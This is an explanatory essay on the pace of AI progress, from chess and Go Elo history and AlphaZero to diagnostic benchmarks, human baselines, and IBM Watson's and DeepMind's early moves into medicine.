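# How fast AI capability has changed, from board games to clinical diagnosis

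## What it means to measure the pace of AI capability

The pace of AI capability is the speed at which computer programs come to match, and then pass, people at particular tasks. Researchers usually measure it as the number of years programs take to move from one level of human skill to another. Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to better than any human, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts. For written diagnostic cases, where the solver reads a patient's history and names the disease, the figure is a few years. Language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text that answer in text, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and o1) overtook the doctors who attempted the same cases soon after researchers first tried the models on them.

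Dividing one figure by the other doesn't show that AI now moves ten times as fast, because the two figures have different start and end points. The chess figure is measured from novice play to the highest rating any person has held. The diagnosis figure is measured from the arrival of language models to the average performance of the participating doctors. But programs have attempted such cases for decades. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* that Ledley and Lusted proposed them as the standard test for diagnostic computers more than 65 years ago. Measured from that proposal, diagnosis took longer than chess.

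The units also differ. Chess ratings are calculated from game results and have no upper limit, while graders score diagnoses as a percentage, which cannot exceed 100. One attempt at a common unit is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

### Benchmarks and human baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems with each other and with people. The main example in diagnosis is the series of clinicopathological conferences in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), each a difficult real case whose confirmed diagnosis serves as the answer key. The cases are teaching material, and *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes them as highly curated, dense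 with information and skewed towards rare diseases or unusual presentations of common ones. Because of this skew, *AI Consilium* (2026), which draws on 300 of the cases, cautions against reading its results as performance in routine practice.

A human baseline is the score a stated group of people gets on the same test as the AI, under stated conditions. It can change considerably with the group and the conditions. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), clinicians working unaided included the right diagnosis among their ten suggestions in 33.6% of NEJM cases, and clinicians who could use search tools did so in 44.4%. A program that scored 40% would have beaten the first group but not the second. Seniority also affects the baseline. On a set of virtual patients, Brodeur and colleagues report perfect marks for written reasoning in 28 of 80 responses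 from attending (fully qualified) physicians and 16 of 72 from residents (physicians still in training).

So the claim that a program is "better than doctors" is incomplete unless it specifies which doctors and how they worked. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took the test, what their qualifications were, how they were recruited and how the human test differed from the machine's. Most medical studies of language models have had no human baseline. Brodeur and colleagues think this was excusable while programs did badly, because their poor performance was clear without a comparison to physicians.

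### The human range and the time to cross it

The human range on a measure runs from a beginner's performance to the best human performance. In chess, it runs from a rating of about 800 to 2882. Crossing time is the number of years AI takes to go from the bottom of that range to the top.

Many figures that seem to show how long AI took to cross the human range cover only part of it. AI Impacts (2020) reports that AI took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into categories. For the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, AI Impacts estimates in *The range of human intelligence* that going from the level of a lesser champion to that of the best player ever took two or three years. It guesses that the whole range, including beginners, took at least a decade.

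The time Go programs took to improve depends heavily on where the count starts. Slate Star Codex's blog essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) gives twenty years if the count starts when programs were weaker than children playing under a heavy handicap, but six months if it starts just before a program first won a game against a professional. AI Impacts starts from the level of a human beginner and gets over thirty years. All three starting points are defensible, so a writer can choose one that makes progress look fast or slow.

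A deeper disagreement is over how wide the range of human ability is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that all human minds occupy a narrow band on the full scale of possible intelligence, so a machine that reaches the bottom of the band should soon surpass the top. AI Impacts argues that the range is wide, because AI took decades to cross it in the games the group examined and because people differ enormously on hard tasks (in one Putnam mathematics competition, a third of entrants scored zero and someone scored 100). It concedes that most of its examples are board games, which may be unusual.

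Studies of diagnosis cannot show how long AI took to go from beginner to expert, because their human baselines usually leave out beginners. The people Brodeur and colleagues compare with o1, for example, are all clinicians, so even the least skilled has already been through medical or nursing training.

### Contamination and saturation

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. If that data includes an NEJM case and its solution, a correct answer may reflect memory. Developers rarely disclose their training data, so researchers have to look for indirect signs. Brodeur and colleagues compared cases published before and after the training cutoff of the model they tested, o1-preview. It listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference well within chance (P = 0.59). This is some evidence against contamination,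 but the percentages imply 109 earlier cases and only 34 later ones, too few to rule out modest help from memory.

Another defence is to test models on unpublished material, but such material tends to be scarce, which makes the results imprecise. The same study used six vignettes that have never been public. On these, o1-preview scored about 20 percentage points above doctors using conventional resources, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 41.

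A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to its maximum that it no longer separates them. ImageNet is an example, since most new models now score near the top. A saturated benchmark can't measure further improvement, so progress looks as if it has stopped. Saturation differs from reaching human level. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that models can pass the human score and still differ measurably from each other.

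Their paper turns the idea into a number. Take the gap between the best model and the fifth best, and divide it by the standard error of that gap (the amount of difference that chance alone would typically produce). If the result is R, then

S = exp(−R²)

and an S near 1 means that the leading models are indistinguishable. By this measure 29 of the 60 language benchmarks they examined show high or very high saturation.

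But the count of 29 depends on a choice about test size. Akhtar and colleagues calculate saturation as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of questions, so that a few huge benchmarks do not dominate the analysis. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 95% and the fifth best 94%. With 100 questions, the standard error is 3.2 points, R is 0.31 and S is 0.91, which they class as very high saturation. With all 10,000, the standard error is 0.32 points, R is 3.1 and S is almost zero. When they used full test sizes, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band. I trust the ranking more than the count of 29.

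### How Elo ratings work

Chess ratings avoid the ceiling altogether. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength that a player earns from results against other rated players. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, then A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

For a lead of 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to that power is 0.562, so the expected score is E = 1/1.562 = 0.64. For a lead of 400 points, the exponent is −1, and E = 1/1.1 = 0.909. The opponent's expected score is 0.091, exactly a tenth of the leader's.

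The official table of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, gives an expected score of 0.64 for a player with a 100-point rating lead and 0.92 for one with a 400-point lead. Real games come close to this. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* reports that favourites scored 88.2% in 836 games with a gap of exactly 400 points.

Only the differences between chess ratings are meaningful. FIDE describes the scale as arbitrary, and adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change nothing, so ratings are strictly comparable only among players in the same pool. Computers and people have mostly played in separate pools, which makes the date when a machine's rating passed the best human's less certain than it looks. Equal gains in rating also do not necessarily take equal effort. A program that rises from 800 to 1200 gains the same advantage over its earlier version as one that rises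 from 2400 to 2800, but there is no reason to think that programmers find the two equally hard to achieve.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Doctors often have to decide whether a patient has a particular disease. A test's sensitivity is the share of diseased cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy cases it clears. Most tests, and most AI programs that read medical images, first produce a number on a continuous scale, and someone has to choose the threshold above which that number counts as a positive result.

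Testing for prostate cancer is a good example. PSA density is the level of prostate-specific antigen in the blood divided by the volume of the prostate, and doctors can use it to decide who should have a biopsy. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* gives a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 16% at a cutoff of 0.08, and 99.6% and 3% at a cutoff of 0.05. The table applies those rates to 1,000 hypothetical men, half of whom have the disease (a share chosen to keep the numbers round).

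| | Cutoff 0.08 | Cutoff 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased, flagged | 490 | 498 |
| Diseased, missed | 10 | 2 |
| Healthy, flagged | 420 | 485 |
| Healthy, cleared | 80 | 15 |
| Sensitivity | 490/500 = 98% | 498/500 = 99.6% |
| Specificity | 80/500 = 16% | 15/500 = 3% |

With the same blood samples and laboratory method, lowering the cutoff catches eight more men with cancer and sends 65 more healthy men for a biopsy. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a needless biopsy, which can't be determined statistically.

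This is why "as good as a doctor" needs two numbers. Imagine 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. A doctor with 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity misses 15 of them and raises 90 false alarms. A program with 95% sensitivity and 75% specificity misses 5 and raises 225. Either could be called better. Overall accuracy doesn't settle the comparison, since a program that labelled all 1,000 patients healthy would be 90% accurate but find none of the sick ones. A fairer method is to set the program's threshold so that its specificity equals the doctor's, and then compare sensitivities.

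Researchers often plot the whole trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* explains that each point on the curve is a different threshold in the same group of patients. The area under the curve is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. This area is a convenient summary, but it averages over all thresholds, including ones that no clinic would choose.

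### Scoring a list of diagnoses

For each NEJM case, the solver produces a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the patient's findings. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is first on the list, and top-10 accuracy is the share in which it is among the first ten. If the patient has sarcoidosis and the solver ranks it fourth, the case counts towards top-10 accuracy but not top-1.

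The choice of scoring criterion can greatly change the reported result. In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, o1-preview ranked the correct diagnosis first in 52% of 143 cases and included it somewhere in its list in 78.3%. When the graders also gave credit for answers that were very close or potentially helpful, the figure for the same cases was 97.9%.

Top-10 accuracy also does not penalize wrong entries, so it resembles sensitivity without specificity. A doctor who investigated all ten suggestions would order many tests, and the patient would bear the burden of testing for the nine that were wrong.

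### Test scores, trial results and routine use

When a chess program beats the champion, it has done everything people wanted from it. But a correct diagnosis is useful only if it changes what happens to a patient, so news of "AI outperforming doctors" can refer to any of three separate events.

One kind of milestone is a program passing a human baseline on a test. This requires only an answer key and some people to compare with, and most of the milestones AI has reached quickly in medicine are of this kind. Even in the most realistic part of their study, in which o1 and two physicians gave second opinions on 76 real emergency cases, Brodeur and colleagues scored the quality of the diagnoses, not whether patients fared better. They call this work a proof of concept and ask for prospective trials, partly because emergency decisions are often about who needs attention first and where the patient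 should go next.

A trial can test whether a program improves outcomes by comparing deaths, complications or missed disease between patients who receive care with it and patients who receive care without it. A high test score is weak evidence that a program will improve outcomes, because a doctor usually decides how to use its output. On the six unpublished vignettes, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, while doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, barely above the 74% scored by doctors without it.

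Another sign of progress is a program's entry into routine use, which researchers can measure by counting clinics, bills or patients. The adoption lag is the time between a system reaching a level of performance and entering routine use, so any ambiguity about when it reached that level makes the lag ambiguous too. Routine use can come before anyone knows whether patients benefit, because hospitals can buy software that no trial has tested.

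## Chess and Go: decades from beginner to champion

The record of machines playing chess goes back to 1957, when Alex Bernstein's team ran a program on the IBM 704 mainframe. The program took eight minutes per move, according to the Internet Chess Club's *A Chronology of Computer Chess* (2025). The roboticist Hans Moravec later published a graph showing a machine with a beginner's rating, about 800 Elo, that same year. AI Impacts starts its count in 1957 and thinks the machine was probably Bernstein's, but it could not find where Moravec got the rating.

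Over the next forty years programs beat better and better players. By 1967 the program MacHack could defeat beginners. In 1968 the computer scientist John McCarthy bet David Levy, the Scottish champion, that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy played the program Chess 4.7 just before the deadline and won the match, though he lost one game and drew another. In 1985 Garry Kasparov, who became world champion later that year, played 32 chess computers at once and won every game. In 1988 the machine Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a grandmaster, and Kasparov still said that "a computer will never beat Karpov or me". IBM's Deep Blue won a game against him in February 1996 but lost the match 4–2. In May 1997 an upgraded Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½.

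The best chess program passed the highest human rating in 2006, nine years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. That year Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which played programs against each other on standard hardware. The human record was then Kasparov's 2851. Magnus Carlsen has since raised it to 2882, but AI Impacts suspects that computers helped him reach that rating, because top players now learn from them.

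The table below shows the best rating on the Swedish list over time, starting with Moravec's estimate. The 1984 figure comes from *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, an online study of how chess programs depend on hardware, and the last row comes from *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022).

| Date | Program | Rating | Points gained per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
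| 1957 | Probably Bernstein's program | About 800 | |
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1631 | 31 |
| 1997 | HIARCS 6.0 | 2418 | 61 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 | 54 |
| July 2020 | Best program on the list | 3558 | 47 |
| December 2022 | Leela Chess Zero | 3575 | 7 |

Programs gained 2,102 points from 1957 to 2006, or about 43 a year, and 656 points in the next 14 years, or about 47 a year. The rate of improvement changed little when programs passed the best human.

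### Why the 1997 match did not prove a higher rating

Six games are too few to show which of two strong players is better. Deep Blue scored 3½ out of 6, or 58%, which corresponds to a lead of about 58 rating points, but a weaker player can easily score that well by luck. If two equal players draw half their games, each has a 39% chance of scoring at least 3½ out of 6. Even a player rated 100 points below the opponent, with an expected score of 0.36 points a game, would win such a match about one time in ten.

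The match a year earlier is another reason for doubt, although Deep Blue had improved since. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* marks Deep Blue at 2900 on its graph but calls the choice a bit arbitrary. Deep Blue was a supercomputer with specialised chess chips, while the Swedish list covers programs on ordinary machines. The best of those in 1997 had a rating of 2418, more than 400 points below Kasparov. A machine first beat the champion in a match in 1997, and a program anyone could buy became stronger than the champion about nine years later.

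### How far to trust the chess curve

The starting point is the weakest part of the series. AI Impacts found a second graph, from a 2002 article by L. Stephen Coles, that shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950. That date is hard to believe, since the first complete chess program appears to date from 1957. Even 1957 may be too early for beginner level. If programs first matched beginners with MacHack in 1967, they took 39 years to cross the human range instead of 49.

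The problem with the crossing date is that people and programs have separate rating pools. The Swedish association used games against human players to align its list with the human scale in 2000. An error in that alignment, or drift over the following six years, would move the crossing date. Programs were gaining about 54 points a year at the time, so an error of 100 points would shift the date by roughly two years. That is a small error in a count of 49 years, but it would be a large one for a skill that AI crossed in three years.

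The pace after 2006 is also less certain than the table suggests. The top rating jumped by about 300 points in 2008, when the association moved to faster four-core computers. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* treats the jump as an artefact of the Swedish list because it does not appear in similar lists. Without 2008, the gain after 2006 falls from 47 points a year to 27. The data therefore rule out a long pause or a sudden leap at the human record, but they cannot show that the pace stayed the same.

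There is also no single top rating for 2026. The Swedish association stopped updating its list at the end of 2023, and the remaining lists disagree by hundreds of points. CCRL, a group of volunteers who test chess programs, rates the open-source program Stockfish at about 3650 on its main list. Pohl (2026) fixes the latest release, Stockfish 19, at 3905 on his own list, with a development version from November at 3920. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists the previous release at 4093 and 3829 in two variants of chess that shuffle the starting positions of the pieces. Pohl argues that no realistic human rating exists for programs this strong, so he now calls his numbers "Celo", for computer Elo, instead of Elo.

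The lists also differ on whether progress continues. On the Swedish list of December 2022, Leela Chess Zero and two versions of Stockfish were within one point of each other, with error margins of at least 25 points. On Pohl's list, Stockfish gained 94 points between version 16 in June 2023 and version 19 in September 2026, or about 30 a year. The opening positions probably explain part of this difference. Pohl starts his games from unbalanced openings designed to reduce draws. These heavily favour White, which won 14,243 of 39,000 games with Stockfish 19, while Black won 41. Even so, 63% of the games were draws. From a balanced start, two nearly perfect programs would draw almost every game, and the Elo formula would then give them nearly equal ratings. Near-perfect play may therefore limit how high chess ratings can go in practice.

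### Separating hardware from software

Computers became much faster during these decades, so a rising rating does not by itself mean that programmers had better ideas. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* tries to separate the effects of hardware and software by running a modern program, Stockfish 8 from 2016, at old speeds. Stockfish 8 has a CCRL rating of 3302 on a 2.4 GHz Athlon processor with 15 minutes for 40 moves. That allows 22.5 seconds a move, enough to examine about 17.5 million positions at 777,000 a second.

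The experiment then ran Stockfish 8 against a copy of itself with half the thinking time, and repeated this twelve times. Each match measured the rating difference between one speed and the next. The table shows every second step.

| Positions per move (thousands) | Rating | Points lost for a fourfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 17,476 | 3302 | |
| 4,369 | 3268 | 34 |
| 1,092 | 3205 | 63 |
| 273 | 3030 | 175 |
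| 68 | 2802 | 228 |
| 17.1 | 2439 | 363 |
| 4.3 | 1903 | 536 |

The program lost 14 points with the first halving and 335 with the last. Extra speed therefore helps a slow computer much more than a fast one, at least with this program. The early matches had only 100 games each, so chance alone could shift the result by about 20 points, but the overall pattern is clear.

Kasparov's level falls between the rows for 68,000 and 273,000 positions. The study estimates that a 1997 home computer could have examined enough positions for Stockfish 8 to match him, whereas the home programs of the time did not reach his level until about 2006. Better software accounts for the difference of roughly ten years. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, about 2,000 times as many as Stockfish 8 would need for a whole move at Kasparov's level.

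The study's speed measurements suggest that 1997 may be slightly late. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 ran Stockfish 8 at 6,200 positions a second, which gives about 140,000 positions in 22.5 seconds and a rating near 2980. According to the study, its matching of speeds to years could be wrong by a factor of a few. Home computers became about twenty times faster at running this program between 1995 and 1999, so an error of a factor of three would shift the date by only a year and a half.

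The Swedish list of December 2022 offers an independent check because it includes different programs on the same computer and the same program on different computers. On a four-core 2.4 GHz machine, Deep Rybka 4, which led the list in 2011, is rated 3193, and Stockfish 9, which led it in 2018, is rated 3437. Seven years of better software added 244 points, while moving Stockfish 9 to a newer processor added just 37. Hardware mattered more at lower speeds, which is consistent with the Stockfish 8 experiment. The 1990s program Mephisto London gained 106 points when its processor went from 12 to 33 MHz.

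There are good reasons not to treat the ten-year figure as a law. Nobody adapted Stockfish 8 to old processors, and doing so might have made it several times faster. In a similar experiment with another program, Houdini 3, extra speed kept improving play for longer. The Stockfish experiment also ran new software on old hardware but not the reverse, so it does not show how well a program from 1997 would play on a computer of today. The division between hardware and software progress is also somewhat artificial, because faster hardware helped produce the better software. Chess programmers test each change by playing thousands of fast games, which they could not have done on the computers of 1997.

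### Go: a later start and the same long climb

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968 as part of his thesis. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, concludes that programs were better than human beginners by 1987 and reached the top human level in 2017. The 1987 date relies on informed guesses, including some by David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program, because programs rarely entered human tournaments then and so had no ratings. Programs may have passed beginners well before 1987, so the progress from beginner to top human level took between 30 and 49 years, where the upper figure counts from Zobrist's program.

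The date for the top level is firmer. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, won a three-game match against Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. Three games are even weaker evidence than Deep Blue's six, so Grace also cites DeepMind's announcement that October of a new version that had beaten the May version in 89 games out of 100. If the May version had at least an 11% chance of winning a game against Ke, the October version should have been at least his equal. A player with an 11% chance in each game would win a three-game match about 3% of the time, so the May version's chance was very probably higher than 11%.

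This argument assumes that an advantage over one opponent carries over to another. It may not do so fully, because a program that trains against itself could become especially good at beating similar programs. But the margin is large enough that the 2017 date still seems right.

### How AlphaGo worked

A traditional chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and scores the positions it reaches with a formula that people wrote. The formula might give points for extra pieces and a well-protected king. This approach works less well in Go because each position has many more legal moves, and because nobody has found a simple formula for judging who is ahead.

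Before AlphaGo, the best Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search. They played many quick, partly random games from the current position and recorded who won. They then spent more time on the moves that had done well so far, gradually building a tree of promising continuations.

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks (programs that learn their settings from examples). The policy network selects promising moves, which narrows the tree. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search can follow fewer lines to the end. Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, describes training in several phases, partly on games from the online server KGS and partly on games AlphaGo played against itself. DeepMind's researchers also wrote some of its features by hand. Even without tree search, AlphaGo was stronger than earlier programs that used it.

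In its first formal match, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Just before AlphaGo's March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, Brundage argued that some of the apparent leap came from spending more on staff and hardware. DeepMind had put 15 to 20 people on the project, while rival programs often had one or two. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. On a single graphics processor, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, the leading programs before it, and perhaps no stronger than the newest version of Zen.

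AlphaGo's rating rose from about 2200 in its smallest configuration to well over 3000 in its largest, or from amateur to professional level, with no change in the algorithm. Brundage suggests that people may therefore occupy a fairly small band of possible skill, which supports Yudkowsky's view that the human range is narrow. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the rise took 280 times as many graphics processors, or about eight doublings. It also began at a good amateur's level, so the comparison leaves out the long climb from beginner to good amateur.

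### What experts had expected

Reports at the time often claimed that experts had thought a computer victory at Go was a decade away. Rémi Coulom, the designer of Crazy Stone, had said so in *Wired*. But Brundage knew of no careful survey of expert opinion, and he found other forecasts that were much closer. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in program strength and predicted superhuman Go programs in four years. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a form of poker, predicted it would take five years at most.

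Yamashita's forecast was off by one year if the Lee match, which AlphaGo won 4–1, marks the crossing, and by two if the Ke match does. This does not show that extending a trend reliably works. Progress slowed after 2011, and Brundage thinks Yamashita might have predicted a later date if he had repeated the calculation in 2015. It is also easy in hindsight to pick out the one forecast that came true. The trend came from small teams with small computers, so it could not show what would happen when a large company decided to spend heavily on the problem.

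### AlphaZero and one method for several games

The October 2017 version of AlphaGo learned without human games. It started with random moves, played against itself and adjusted its networks to better predict the moves and results that its search produced. Better networks made the search stronger, which gave the networks better examples to learn from. In December DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which applied the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The programmers supplied the rules of each game but no opening theory or formula for judging positions.

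AlphaZero reached the level of Stockfish 8 after about four hours of training. In 100 games against it, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, for a score of 64%, which corresponds to a lead of 100 rating points. It did slightly less well in games that started from twelve popular openings, scoring 61% (733 points to 467). The comparison was not entirely fair, since AlphaZero ran on Google's specialised chips and Stockfish on ordinary processors.

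Machines took 49 years to master chess if we include the time researchers spent finding the method, or four hours if we count only the computation after that. Those four hours also required a great deal of hardware. The four-hour figure is little help in predicting how quickly AI would master a skill for which researchers have no method yet, or one without exact rules and an instant, reliable score for every attempt.

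Before the Lee match, Brundage had said two results would raise his opinion of AlphaGo's methods: success through self-play alone and superhuman play at other games. DeepMind achieved both within two years. He also distinguished a general method for building narrow systems from a system that is itself general. That distinction still applies to AlphaZero, since a copy trained on chess cannot play Go without being retrained.

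### How people can still beat superhuman Go programs

A program's rating reflects its average performance against the opponents it usually meets, so a high rating can hide a serious weakness. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed this in 2022 and 2023 with KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. They trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The opponent was otherwise weak at Go, and human amateurs beat it easily.

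The attack worked by getting KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late to save the stones. People can learn the technique, and Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, used it to beat top programs without a computer's help. The attack also worked against other Go programs.

In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training programs on positions that contained the trap, training them repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some of these programs resisted known attacks, but none withstood attackers newly trained against them. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. Surpassing the best human on average is therefore a weaker achievement than playing reliably against everyone, and it came much sooner.

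### Language models at the chessboard

General language models are much weaker at chess than dedicated programs, even though they arrived decades later. In August 2025 Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, held a chess tournament for eight of these models. They received the game as text and had no tools, so they could not run a chess program. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. Chessdom, a chess news site, gives an estimated human rating of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4. AI Impacts quotes 1500 for an average player.

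Some researchers have had to test language models against very weak chess opponents to get informative results. *LLM CHESS* (2025) first tested models against a player that chose its moves at random, then tested the best ones against a chess program weakened to between 250 and 750 Elo. Newer models have improved. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports that Gemini 3 plays much better than Gemini 2.5 and that Gemini 3 models took the top two places on Kaggle's chess leaderboard, though Google owns both the models and the platform.

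By late 2026, estimated chess ratings for the best general models range from about 1150 to something over 2000. The lower figure comes from a test in which models forfeit games by making illegal moves, often because they have lost track of the board. The higher figures come from *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), by Adithya Bhaskar, Jeffrey Cheng and Danqi Chen of Princeton. They played each model in 32 games against eight chess programs and converted the results to the scale of Lichess, an online chess site. Their own model, Queen, scored 2697, more than 600 points above OpenAI's Sol and more than 450 above Google's Gemini, which puts Gemini below about 2250. If the scales were comparable, a player rated 2250 could expect to score about one point in 3,000 games against Stockfish, rated 3650.

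Language models can play much better chess when they are trained on the game. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a chess-trained model with the architecture of Llama, a family of language models, and estimates its rating at 2630, compared with about 1750 for the general model GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. Such training can produce narrow skill. The paper also describes a smaller model that played at about 2000 with White but lost every game with Black, because in its training games a strong program had always played White.

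Queen, by contrast, combines a network from Leela Chess Zero, which reads the board, with a small language model, which learns to turn that reading into a move and a written explanation. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) describes this design and reports that the language model without the network has a rating of 514 and lost all 32 of its games. That may be a misreading, since the Princeton paper attributes the 32 losses to a model with a different name, C1-4B. It is more useful to compare Queen with the network inside it, which has a rating of 2987. Queen is rated 290 points lower, a loss that Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen attribute to the difficulty of putting expert knowledge into words.

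## From games to hospitals: IBM Watson and DeepMind

IBM and DeepMind both moved into medicine after building programs that beat human champions. IBM followed Deep Blue with Watson, a question-answering system that won at *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and then offered the technology to cancer hospitals. Its best-known hospital project ended without going into use. DeepMind began working on eye scans in 2016, the year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Its eye system matched leading specialists in a test in 2018 but was still not in routine use in early 2025.

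### How Watson answered a clue

*Jeopardy!* contestants hear a clue and race to press a buzzer. Whoever presses first must answer, and a wrong answer costs money, so a good player has to judge quickly how likely an answer is to be right. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) estimated in *Building Watson* that a champion-level machine would have to answer about 70% of clues, get more than 80% of those right, and take no more than three seconds per clue.

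Watson first identified the kind of answer the clue called for, such as a city or a film. It then searched a stored library of encyclopaedias, dictionaries, news articles and other texts, and extracted several hundred candidate answers. This search was deliberately loose, because Watson could not recover a correct answer it missed at this stage. Even so, the top 250 candidates included the correct answer for only about 85% of clues.

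A quick filter then cut the list to about 100 candidates. Watson searched its library again for passages supporting each one, and more than 50 scoring programs rated what it found. For example, the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974" might lead to a passage stating that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. Scorers that compare words rate "Ford" and "Nixon" almost equally, since both names appear in the passage. A scorer that compares grammatical structure rates Nixon higher, because he received the pardon.

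Finally, a statistical model combined each answer's scores into one estimate of how likely that answer was to be correct. IBM had trained this model on questions with known answers to determine how much weight to give each scorer. Watson buzzed only when its confidence in the best answer was high enough.

IBM made fast progress on *Jeopardy!* clues. After four weeks of adaptation, its previous question-answering system answered 13% of them correctly. By the end of 2008, Watson could attempt 70% of clues and get about 70% of those right, but it needed two hours per clue on a single processor. By 2010 it was getting about 85% of its attempts right, and IBM had cut the time to three to five seconds by spreading the work over 2,500 processor cores.

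Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, answered 62% of clues and got 92% of those right. The comparison favors Watson, because Jennings had to beat two opponents to the buzzer, while IBM's test let Watson attempt any clue it was confident about. Watson beat two human champions in January 2011, after Ferrucci's team had worked on it for almost four years (Ferrucci, 2013). Ferrucci and colleagues had warned beforehand that a few games could not give a statistically meaningful measure of strength, which was also true of Deep Blue's match.

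### Watson in cancer care

Before the match, IBM had tested whether Watson could answer other kinds of questions. Ferrucci and colleagues tried it on questions from TREC, a long-running competition for search and question-answering systems. In 2010 Watson answered 51% of them correctly before adaptation and 67% afterwards. To adapt it, the researchers added components built for TREC and retrained the final scoring model on TREC questions. IBM could therefore adapt the design to a new field if that field had plenty of questions with known answers.

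The best-known attempt to use Watson in a hospital was Oncology Expert Advisor, a project that began in 2012 at the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. The system would analyse the records of patients with lung cancer and leukaemia so that clinicians could "offer care advice and match patients with clinical trials", according to the university audit quoted in ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017).

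MD Anderson put the project on hold in late 2016. Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* reports that the project had cost more than $62.1 million, according to the audit. Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM* reports that the hospital had not put the system into use. Nobody had updated the software to work with the hospital's new patient-record system, so it could not read current patients' data. The Cancer Letter's *Audit* (2017) adds that MD Anderson had skirted the university's purchasing rules.

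The audit reviewed purchasing, so it is not evidence that Watson gave bad advice. The university also did not rule out working with IBM again. Xconomy's *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project* reports that the university was looking for new partners and that previous ones could apply.

Doubts about the quality of Watson's advice concern a separate product, Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations. The documents linked the problem to training on a small number of hypothetical patients instead of real ones. Because hypothetical patients have no outcomes, a system trained on them can learn which treatments the doctors who wrote the cases prefer, but not whether those treatments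 work.

Published studies of Watson for Oncology mostly measured concordance, or how often its advice matched that of local cancer doctors. In the best-known study, from a hospital in Bengaluru, concordance was 93% across 638 breast cancer cases. A case counted as a match if the doctors' choice was among the treatments Watson either recommended or listed for consideration, which is more lenient than counting only the recommended ones. Concordance also cannot show that a system is better than doctors, because a program that copied all their mistakes would score 100%, higher than one that corrected some of them. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

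### DeepMind and the Moorfields eye scans

DeepMind's move into medicine started in 2015, when Pearse Keane, an eye specialist at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, read a magazine profile of the company and wrote to one of its founders on LinkedIn (Jones, 2025, *The human driving AI in ophthalmology*). Moorfields was then doing about 1,000 optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans a day, which use infrared light to build a three-dimensional picture of the retina. The hospital had too few experts to read them all quickly, and in 2016 it agreed to share a million scans with DeepMind.

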